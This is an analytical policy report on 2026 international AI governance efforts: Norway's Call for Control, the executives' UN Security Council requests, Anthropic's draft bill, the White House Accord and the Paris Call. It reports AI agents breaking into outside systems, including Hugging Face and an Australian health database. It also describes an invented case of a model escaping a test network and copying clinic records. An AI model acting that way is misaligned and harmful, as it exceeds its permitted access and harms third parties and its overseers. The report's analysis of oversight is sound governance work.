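Two Norwegian academics were more critical of the Call. *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026) quotes Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, who said that the Call had no real power and that Støre's signature did not control what an American company develops. Goodwin saw it as another case of Europe choosing to regulate when it should also innovate. Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, pointed out that there was no treaty, obligation or possibility of sanctions. He described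 the Call as a promise to want to make rules, which overstates it, because the leaders made no such promise.

A broader problem underlies Goodwin's objection. Countries without leading developers were asking others to restrain themselves, and would lose little if the others agreed. An American official could reasonably ask what Norway or Latvia was giving up. The request would carry more weight if it came from a government that had to hold back its own companies.

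Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, more or less accepted the criticism. Asked on NRK what a call changes, he replied that one could well ask, but that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means available. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reports his reasoning that the frontier lay with a few companies in a few countries, while the technology's effects were global. Støre has also conceded that international control cannot succeed without the United States and China.

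Micaelsen's answer convincingly defends these countries' right to speak. People exposed to a danger can object to it without owning its source, and a break-in can happen to an organisation anywhere. The answer is less convincing in its claim that Norway had no other means. American companies sell their models in the signatories' markets, and the EU's AI Act already imposes duties on developers that do. Chipmakers also need machines from ASML, a Dutch company, to produce the most advanced AI chips. The signatories therefore have some leverage, which they did not threaten to use in the Call. If they used it, they could lose access to the best models or provoke American retaliation.

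Goodwin did not rule out that such calls could be useful in the long run, but argued that the race was happening now. That seems the stronger criticism, because a call that leads to an institution in five years may succeed diplomatically and still come too late for the models that worried its signatories.

### Norway's next steps

On 12 November, Micaelsen and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in Oslo. Britain's AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, are to share methods for testing models and knowledge of the risks. The ministers also agreed to look for ways British and Norwegian governance initiatives could support each other, which may lessen the effect of Britain's absence from the Call in September.

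Most of this falls under a commitment to "explore collaboration" and depends on available resources. The ministers also said that their statement creates no rights or obligations. It covers plans to jointly develop and test AI for defence, so the two governments want both closer control of frontier AI and more military use of AI.

A day later, Norway's digitalisation ministry appointed an expert group to assess quickly what AI means for the country's basic security interests, according to Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser* (2026). The group could help the government decide which tests it needs. Neither step requires a company to let anyone test a model before release.

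## What AI company leaders have asked governments to do

Two days after the launch of the Call for Control, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the UN Security Council. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that people could lose control of AI, and asked for common testing standards and a system for reporting incidents. Britain promised to take up the subject in the G20, the United States rejected any "new global governance structure", and China warned against technological blocs. Altman and Amodei had been warning about severe risks for more than three years, and their requests had become much more specific in that time. But in October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had circulated in the US Congress, and it was weaker than what Amodei had proposed in public.

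### From one sentence to three plans

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. They agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was easy to sign because it contained no demand on anyone in particular.

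None of the three signed either of the two best-known open letters of 2025, which did make demands. In September, scientists, former heads of state and others urged governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed that letter. A month later, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public supported it. A chief executive who signed would have been asking governments to stop the company's main project. Trade unions, religious groups and safety campaigners endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March text on keeping humans in charge of AI, but no frontier developer did.

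By then the executives were making their own proposals. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Altman suggested a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). All three men attended the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June, and by mid-July each had published a plan for regulating frontier AI.

Amodei argued for mandatory third-party testing of models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He wrote that officials should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that proved too dangerous, as quoted in Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. He also thought that transparency rules for companies were no longer enough, according to Editorji's *AI risks are here, time for tough rules* (2026).

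Altman's plan, in the Financial Times on 1 July, was more international. He wanted a forum led by the United States that would set standards, analyse models' abilities and risks, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). A country that ignored the rules would lose access to the best models, so governments would have a reason to join, which the Call for Control does not give them. But China objects to "exclusive groups" and would probably consider this forum one of them.

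Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, compared the three plans:

- **Testing:** all three executives want independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. This goes further than their companies' promises in Seoul.
- **Who regulates:** all three want a single body to set standards, certify companies and restrict access to models that it judges too dangerous.
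- **Washington's role:** all three want the United States in charge, but they disagree about how much power its government should have. Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, with the power to stop a release outright.

These rivals agree on a lot, including the mandatory testing that the 22 leaders demanded in September. But they disagree about the most important power, which is the power to block a model's release. If a standards body can only withhold a certificate, the company can still choose to release the model.

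### Asking for the means to slow down

Employees of frontier AI companies made a different request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement that 1,386 of them signed. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence.

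The signatories want the option to slow down if AI research speeds up beyond what people can understand or control, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argue that nobody has this option today, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone and no one has the technical or political means to slow everyone at once.

Some signatories added comments that show how hard this would be. Sutskever wrote that it would work only if countries did it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the US government became involved.

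In September Amodei published a long essay on how to slow down. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity, and Altman and Elon Musk also said that development should slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei wanted frontier developers to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from the United States and other democratic governments. For agreements that would include authoritarian governments, he described three levels of difficulty:

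1. a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, which he considered the most feasible;
2. an agreement to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body;
3. a "speed limit" on AI that can develop improved versions of itself.

He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. In his view, a country that slowed from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress would give up little strategic advantage. The comparison is weakest on verification, because inspectors can count missile launchers in satellite images but can't tell from them whether a data centre is running a customer's software or training a new model.

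Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. This proposal did not depend on any government. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

The Security Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, where China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. At a meeting in September 2025, Britain's deputy prime minister said that the only way forward was "resilience", according to a United Nations meeting record. The 2026 meeting was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France, which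 held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting. It argued that the subject fell within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because AI was making expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to get (Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026)).

The speakers' main evidence was the summer's break-ins. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that before the meeting, Hugging Face had counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days, and Anthropic had added a fourth case to the three it had reported by July. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

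The three chief executives who spoke were Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Yoshua Bengio spoke as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel. The table lists their requests, mostly as Xinhua reported them.

| Speaker | Standards and testing | Incidents | Other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Common ways to measure abilities and assess risks | Fast, accurate reporting; secure channels for sharing new vulnerabilities and threats | Companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be kept safe |
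| Amodei | Common global tests for misuse and loss of control; ways to verify commitments | Notification of incidents that matter for global security | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons |
| Delangue | Stronger global standards for monitoring | Mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the records of what an agent did | More use of open-source AI |
| Bengio | Licences for frontier AI | A common definition of an incident and a shared way to report them | Agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |

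All four wanted better incident reporting, and the common definition Bengio asked for would fill a gap in the Call for Control. It is also the easiest of these requests for a government to grant.

Altman's most demanding request was for a rule against building a system without strong evidence of safety. The rule would cover even models that companies use only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But Altman did not specify what counts as strong evidence or who would judge it, and OpenAI had not predicted what its own agents would do in July.

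At the Council, Amodei proposed the two easier levels from his September essay, the weapons ban and the common tests, but left out the speed limit. This was probably realistic, since the United States and China each have a veto there, but it meant that governments heard a milder proposal than the one he had said was needed.

### Delangue's case for openness

Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was the victim of the July attack, drew a different lesson from it than the other two executives. He said the biggest danger was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", in which attackers have better systems than defenders, and a few companies or countries have far more of the technology than everyone else. He also warned against describing AI with science-fiction imagery or as if it were a person, arguing that fear should not drive decisions about the technology.

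The attack gave him some evidence. According to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), Hugging Face used a Chinese open-source model in its defence after the safeguards on American models hindered its work. Delangue told the magazine that attackers "obviously don't respect any guardrails" and that defenders therefore needed the same abilities.

This is a good argument for giving trusted defenders access to models with fewer restrictions, but a less convincing one for releasing such models to everybody, because attackers can download them too. Hugging Face also makes money from hosting open models. Mandatory sharing of agent traces, which he also requests, would let outside researchers study how an agent went wrong, but a full record of a successful attack would also show attackers how to repeat it. A rule could reduce this danger by delaying publication until the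 victims had fixed the flaws.

### Could the companies slow down by themselves?

Altman and Amodei both told the Council that they would slow down if safety required it. Altman said that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do it again, and that he did not believe the company was locked in a race that prevented it. Amodei promised to slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe, but said that the risks were bigger than any one company. ABC News pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) that both companies had released new models in the week before they spoke.

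The companies may have had good reasons to think those models were safe, so the releases do not prove that the promises were empty. But outsiders had no agreed standard for checking this.

Bengio was much blunter, saying that the companies "admit their products pose catastrophic risks, yet offer no convincing technical solutions". He told the ambassadors that the race "is not a law of nature" but the result of the companies' own choices. The companies have said they would slow down if they could, and Bengio argued that they can.

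Bengio is right that no law stops a company from delaying a model, and Altman's own remarks support him. But one company's delay would do little to reduce the overall danger if the others continued. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* worry about how fast the whole frontier is advancing, which no single company controls. Bengio's argument therefore supports both expecting more of each company and introducing the licences he asked for, because a licence would apply to all the developers in a country.

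### How the states replied

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, accepted the executives' warning. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he said, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He said Britain would put control of AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. The G20 is a more useful forum than a group of like-minded countries because it includes the United States and China, but their membership also makes agreement harder. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the atom in the early nuclear age and wanted countries to write the rules within the UN.

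The United States refused. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He told governments to build their own expertise and institutions and to share good practice with one another (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*). A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global regulation of AI, and that the country was well ahead of China and would stay ahead.

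This left the executives' plans without a leader, because all of them had put the United States in charge. Kratsios objected to the US-led international rules that the executives wanted. He did not object to American leadership, and he invited allies to share in the benefits of American technology.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned governments not to form a "petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology or make others choose sides. He said every country should be free to choose its own AI technology and that countries should promote open-source models. Western reports focused on these remarks, but the fuller Chinese account in 东南网's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) shows that he also supported much of the safety agenda. Fu called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with AI's risks, and for people to keep the final decision when armed forces use AI. He wanted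 a broadly supported global framework, with the UN as the main channel.

On paper, then, China was closer than the United States to what Altman and Amodei asked for. But Altman wanted a forum under American leadership, and Amodei wanted democracies to coordinate before dealing with authoritarian governments. Fu warned against such arrangements and did not endorse outside tests of Chinese models.

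Russia's deputy ambassador took a narrower view. He said that states should decide on controls nationally and that any dialogue should be between governments and rest on consensus, according to the Xinhua report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). Under that arrangement, every government would have a veto and companies would have no formal role.

The Security Council is the most powerful body the companies have appealed to because, unlike the General Assembly, it can adopt decisions that bind every UN member. But any of its five permanent members can block such a decision, and three of them disagreed with the executives about who should write the rules. Altman reminded the ambassadors that countries that "don't always like each other very much" had cooperated on powerful technologies before, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*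 (2026). Those countries usually cooperated through treaties that the leading powers had negotiated first. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at the White House the day after Altman spoke.

### The bill Anthropic circulated in Congress

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill is better evidence of what the company would accept as law than a speech at the UN. Safety campaigners said it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The Next Web described the dispute in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

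The draft differs from Amodei's June proposal mainly in who bears the burden of proof. The FAA does not let an airliner carry passengers until the manufacturer has shown that it meets the safety rules. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could stop a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would quickly need strong evidence about a new model, much of which only the developer would have. They would also find it hard to show that a danger was imminent if it might take a year to appear.

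The draft would also let evaluators work without a licence. Amodei had wanted mandatory third-party tests, but without licensing, a developer could look for a lenient evaluator. The bill would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite.

Anthropic could have publicly backed a stricter bill that already had supporters in Congress, then compromised later. Instead, it started from the weaker position, in private. This weakens an otherwise reasonable defence of its draft. No federal law lets the US government block a dangerous model, so even a power that depends on a court would be new. Trump had opposed global regulation and called fears about AI a hoax, and a bill he would veto protects nobody. A company may also sensibly argue for one thing in an essay and draft something more modest for Congress.

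### Why developers ask for rules

People have offered several explanations for why companies ask governments to regulate them. They are not exclusive, but they predict different conduct.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Sincere alarm | Warnings even when they are unwelcome, and costly steps that no law requires |
| A race that no company can leave alone | Requests for limits on everyone, and new releases until those limits exist |
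| The wish for one rulebook | Support for national rules that replace state laws |
| Protection from smaller rivals | Rules that small companies cannot afford, and limits on open-weight models |
| Protection from liability | Offers to accept tests in return for immunity from lawsuits |

There is good evidence that the alarm is sincere. Altman and Amodei made their appeal at the UN a day after their own president had rejected the idea, so it was unlikely to win them favour in Washington. Letting outside evaluators into the office is a real concession. OpenAI also said that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Many of the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* presumably own shares in their companies and could lose money if progress slowed. Bengio told the Council that many people suspect the warnings of being a marketing stunt, but that independent experts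 had confirmed the behaviour that prompted them.

The companies' positions have moved back and forth. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later, at another Senate hearing, he said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By July 2026 he wanted outsiders to test models before release. In 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to narrow a safety bill in a way that would sharply limit what the state could do before any harm occurred, but Amodei now wants the federal government to be able to block models in advance. Executives' growing alarm as the models became more dangerous could explain the latest change, but not Altman's retreat in 2025, when the models were already much more capable than in 2023.

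The idea of a race fits more of what the companies have said and done. Both called for slower progress and released new models within a week, and Anthropic gave competition as a reason when it weakened its promise to pause. A race would also explain why the companies need governments, since competitors that agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law. But Altman's statements fit this explanation badly. He said that OpenAI was not trapped in a race and did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. If he meant it, OpenAI could do considerably more by itself than it has done.

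The companies' wish for a single set of rules best explains the details of their proposals. Constantin reports that all three plans favor American leadership over a patchwork of state laws or rival national rules. Altman welcomed a "federal framework", and Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state laws. A single set of rules is cheaper to follow and, if strict, can also be better for safety. But a weak federal law could override stronger state laws, such as California's, so whether a federal bill replaces state law matters as much as what it requires.

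Large companies that want regulation are often suspected of seeking protection from smaller rivals, but the evidence for that here is mixed. All three plans are aimed at the most powerful models, which small companies do not build today. They might in a few years, and a threshold that stayed at today's level would then apply to them. A body that can restrict access to dangerous models would also have most reason to worry about open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, so they would benefit from restrictions on open-weight ones, whether or not that was their motive. Delangue's complaint about a few companies having power over everyone else is strongest on this point.

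The liability explanation has the least evidence. Brakel of the Future of Life Institute warned governments against a liability shield, but none of the executives is known to have asked the Security Council for one, and the main complaints about Anthropic's draft concerned other things. In 2024 Anthropic even argued that California should rely more on holding companies responsible after a catastrophe. The explanation could still be right, because a company would be more likely to bring up immunity while negotiating a bill than in a speech.

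The executives probably fear what they describe, and competition probably makes them unwilling to act on that fear by themselves. A legislator can't infer from either point how strict a developer wants the law to be. The draft bill is better evidence. It suggests that Anthropic, which has asked for more than most of its competitors, would accept a government power to stop a model as long as the government rarely had the evidence to use it.

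## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, six days after the Security Council meeting, President Trump and leaders of six American companies signed a safety agreement. The companies promised to monitor their models, to have both an internal team and an outside auditor check the monitoring, and to make a committee of directors responsible for getting problems fixed. No government agency, American or foreign, has a role in these arrangements. The accord is the Trump administration's alternative to international oversight, and it covers the danger from unreleased models, which the Call for Control missed. But each company decides how strict its checks are, and nobody outside the company can use the accord to force it to fix a problem.

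### The text

Trump published the accord on the social network Truth Social. It has two pages, one of them for signatures, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* gives the document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The better-known name comes from an executive order that Trump signed the same day, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The accord's name therefore refers to AI in general, not to the superhuman AI that some campaigners want to ban, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*.

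The signatories start from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. A company that trains and deploys frontier models should then set up four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The controls cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
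2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that problems are fixed.

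The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, according to *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026), a news agency report that quotes much of the accord's text.

The weakest words in the accord are "as intended". The internal team and the outside auditor both check whether the controls work as the company designed them, not whether the model is safe. If a company's control is to have staff read one in every thousand test records, and they do, an auditor can truthfully report that the control is working, even though the company will miss almost everything in the other 999.

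Large companies already use a similar arrangement for their accounts, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and an audit committee of the board. The AI companies have copied it without the outside standards, published opinions or inspectors. Financial auditors apply accounting standards that the company did not write, and listed companies must publish the auditor's opinion. Congress also created a board to inspect auditors after Enron collapsed in 2001 despite having an outside auditor and a committee of outside directors.

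### Who signed for each company

The chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang) signed the accord. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which Tom's Hardware calls SpaceXAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company instead of Sam Altman. This may be only because Altman was speaking at OpenAI's developer conference that day, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

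Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord. Both made commitments in Seoul that still apply, but neither has promised an outside auditor or a board committee under the accord. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, did sign. The accord applies to Nvidia's models and does not restrict who can buy its chips.

All six companies had already joined the Seoul commitments. The accord goes further on outside scrutiny, which was optional in Seoul. It is weaker on the most important point because, unlike the Seoul text, it has no threshold for unacceptable risk and no promise to stop.

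### An example: a model gets out during a test

Suppose a company is testing how well a new model can break into computers. The test network should be sealed off, but somebody has set it up wrongly. The model reaches the internet, guesses a password and copies patient records from a clinic's database. (The example is invented, but Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their tests.)

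The engineers running the test, or the software monitoring it, should be the first to detect the intrusion, though the engineers may notice nothing at the time. The company has by then already failed to keep its model out of other people's systems, but the accord gives the engineers no instructions for what to do next, such as stopping the test, saving the records or calling the clinic.

The internal team should then find out why the controls failed and make sure someone fixes them. Companies are supposed to "empower" this team, but the signatories did not say whether it can halt a test or delay a release when an executive objects. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

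The outside auditor is more independent but may arrive late, because the accord does not require the company to tell the auditor about the break-in when it happens and sets no schedule for audits. The signatories also did not settle who chooses and pays the auditor. If the company does, as with most audits, a strict auditor risks losing a client.

The board committee is the last body in the chain to hear of a fault and the only one that can force a repair, because a board can overrule or dismiss the company's managers. If the directors accept management's view that the fault was minor, the process ends. Some boards also have little power to insist on a repair. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and could replace directors who opposed him.

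The clinic may never find out unless the company chooses to tell it or some other law requires the company to. The government and the other five companies may not find out either, and those companies might have made the same mistake with their own test networks. The company could warn them at the regular meetings, but the accord mentions only standards and best practices as the subject. Without a warning, the other companies could miss similar break-ins by their own models. Anthropic found its models' break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed one.

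### What "morally binding" means

The accord is legally a voluntary commitment by the companies and creates no new regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but unlike a constitution, it cannot be enforced in court. His signature adds publicity and some political pressure, but he promised nothing on the government's behalf.

The wording is firmer than in many declarations. The four layers are introduced with "should", but the companies add at the end that each company is "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. They set no deadline, though, so a company that still had no board committee in two years could say it was working on one.

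The promise could also gain some legal force indirectly. A company that falsely told customers or investors it had an independent auditor might break the rules against misleading them. That would be fairly easy to prove, and much easier than showing that a company's controls were not "robust", the word the signatories used.

The signatories also wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", referring to the four layers. A law that only codified them could punish a company for not having an auditor, but it would not let the government test a model or block its release. In June, Amodei had proposed giving the government those powers, and several bills in Congress would do so.

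### The administration's case for self-policing

Trump argued that the accord was the best way to balance progress with safety, and praised the industry for its "tremendous self-policing". Earlier that day, he had promised not to "stifle" the technology. He also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The United States also rejected new global structures at the Security Council, so the administration has been fairly consistent in its position that American companies should look after the safety of American models.

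Self-policing has a stronger argument in its favor than the one Trump gave. A company's own staff can usually see what a model does in training before anyone else can, and they can change a faulty test the same day. The companies can set up all four layers without waiting for Congress or another country. Regulators would need much of this anyway, because an inspector can learn little from a company that keeps poor records of its tests.

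The accord is also better aimed at the summer's break-ins than the Call for Control, as the comparison shows.

| | Call for Control | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Companies, governments and UN members, few of whom signed | The six companies that signed |
| When companies check models | Before deployment | During training and deployment |
| What outsiders assess | The risks, with enough access to do so | Whether the company's controls work as intended |
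| Who hears about incidents | Governments share reports of serious ones | The company's own board committee |
| International body | UN members should explore creating one | None |

The objection to self-policing is that when it fails, most of the harm falls on people outside the companies, such as the clinic and its patients in the example. Competition also discourages thorough checks, and Anthropic cited competition when it withdrew its promise to pause. A common minimum standard would reduce that pressure. The companies could agree on one at their meetings, but they would be writing their own standard.

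The accord's more basic gap as an alternative to international oversight is that it leaves out other countries. People all over the world use these companies' models, and one of the systems that OpenAI's agents broke into belonged to the Australian government, but the accord gives Australia no information and no say. The accord also doesn't apply to Chinese developers, whose models Americans can download, so self-policing by American companies cannot replace an agreement that covers both countries.

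### Supporters and critics

Most of the praise came from people who had signed the accord or worked for Trump. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that Pichai called the moment "historic and consequential". Zuckerberg said the aim was to give customers and the American people confidence in the technology, and called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could accept. His point about industry-wide acceptance has some weight, since the six companies disagree about how dangerous their products are.

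Amodei also called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership, and Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. The two views lead to different policies, because the clause about future laws is a plan of sorts if the accord is a start, but is there for reassurance if the job is done.

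Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This objection is hard to answer because it holds even if every company keeps its word. Newsweek's commentary, summarized in *Media Monitor* (2026), mocks the accord, arguing that AI cannot conceive of morality and that few people associate the word with American boardrooms. The first argument misses the point because executives, not AI systems, made the promise. The second is a fair warning about relying on conscience when a lot of money is at stake.

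The accord lets each company decide what an independent evaluation should involve, a question that specialists in testing have tried to settle. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares several open letters on AI oversight. In a September letter, more than 200 evaluators, academics and others said that the conditions for credible evaluation should be increasingly standardized, codified and enforced. In an October letter, 141 signatories called for shared standards so that results would be comparable between countries. Such standards could stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, but only if companies had to follow them.

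### What has followed

On 4 October Trump announced a federal task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The government could use the task force to collect information about dangerous models, but the earlier accord does not oblige the companies to provide any.

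In November 2026, Smith, Link and colleagues at EY, one of the world's largest audit firms, advised company boards to oversee AI more actively (*What boards need to know about the White House Accord*). EY stands to gain if more companies hire outside auditors for their AI.

It is harder to tell how far the companies have implemented the four layers. They can meet in private and complete an audit without publishing it, so a lack of news doesn't show whether they have done so. Each company could easily reduce this uncertainty by naming its auditor and the directors on its committee.

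## The Paris Call of November 2026 and the proposed Manchester Compact

On 9 November 2026, six weeks after President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord, President Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers in Paris and by video. Heads of government and chief executives signed the resulting Paris Call on the same list. They promised to evaluate frontier models in a common way, to have the means to shut models down, and to share warnings. The shutdown promise is probably the most useful, because it covers training and internal use, which the Call for Control did not cover. But the signatories set no level of risk at which a company must stop, and neither the United States nor China signed. Three weeks later, Britain proposed taking similar aims to the G20, which includes both countries.

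### Who signed

Two governments published different lists of signatories, a day apart.

| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | From the United States: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. From Europe: Mistral AI, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia and Domyn. From Canada: Cohere. From Japan: Sakana AI | The same, without Sakana AI |
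| Other groups | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

The Prime Minister of Canada noted that the declaration was still open and the list was being updated, so the later list on Government.nl is the better guide. According to the Dutch page, all nine leaders signed on 9 November. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone may have joined too late in the day for the Canadian list. Neither government explains why Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is missing from the later list. It may have withdrawn, or the first list may have been wrong. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) still reported the older figures of six countries and ten companies on the evening of 10 November, hours after the Dutch list appeared.

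The wording also differs in one place, the preamble, where the signatories call for "tangible and immediate results" on several subjects. The Dutch version and the host's own, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include verification among them, but the Canadian version does not. The difference has little practical effect because the word does not appear again.

Five of the nine Paris signatories (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had signed the Call for Control at its launch. The other 15 of the Call's original 20 countries, including Germany, Australia and Singapore, are not on the Paris list, although the Paris signatories cite the Call as part of the groundwork for their text. This may have more to do with whom Macron invited than with any change of mind. The Paris list is shorter but has more economic weight, with four G7 members (Britain,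 Canada, France and Japan) to the Call's two. Every G7 government except the United States and Italy has signed at least one of the two declarations.

Of the companies that signed in Paris, only OpenAI and Anthropic compete to build the most capable model. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed the White House Accord with them but are not on the Paris list. Microsoft signed in Paris but had not signed the Accord. Black Forest Labs makes image generators, Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, and Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models. It is unclear how far a promise by "developers of frontier models" applies to these three.

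Stanciuc reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. Four of the nine companies are American and made promises alongside foreign leaders that the US government did not make.

### Which sentences commit

The Paris Call has three parts, on evaluation, responsibility and information sharing. Each mixes promises with statements of opinion, and the table separates them.

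| Subject | Who | Strength | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluation** | | | |
| A common framework for evaluating models and managing risks | All | Commit to establish | No deadline; builds on existing frameworks |
| Publishing evaluation results in a standard format | All | Agree | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
| A public repository | All | Agree | Its contents are only suggestions |
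| **Responsibility** | | | |
| Following official safety standards | All | Commit | Authorities must first set or recognize them |
| Legal responsibility for large-scale damage | Governments | Recognize | No promise to legislate |
| Disclosing capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | Commit | No format or timing |
| Supporting independent evaluation | Developers | Commit | "Where appropriate"; "consistent with existing practices" |
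| Means to shut models down | Developers | Commit | Only operations "within their control" |
| Removal of a model's safeguards | Developers | Acknowledge | No action promised |
| Continuous risk management and internal testing | Developers | Recognize | No action promised |
| A governance structure with independent oversight | Developers | Commit to work on it | No end point |
| **Information sharing** | | | |
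| Sharing information and early warnings | All | Commit | No procedure |
| Classifying and sharing serious incidents | All | Recognize the value | No duty to report |
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments | Commit | Concerns about "systemic risks", on "reasonable grounds" |

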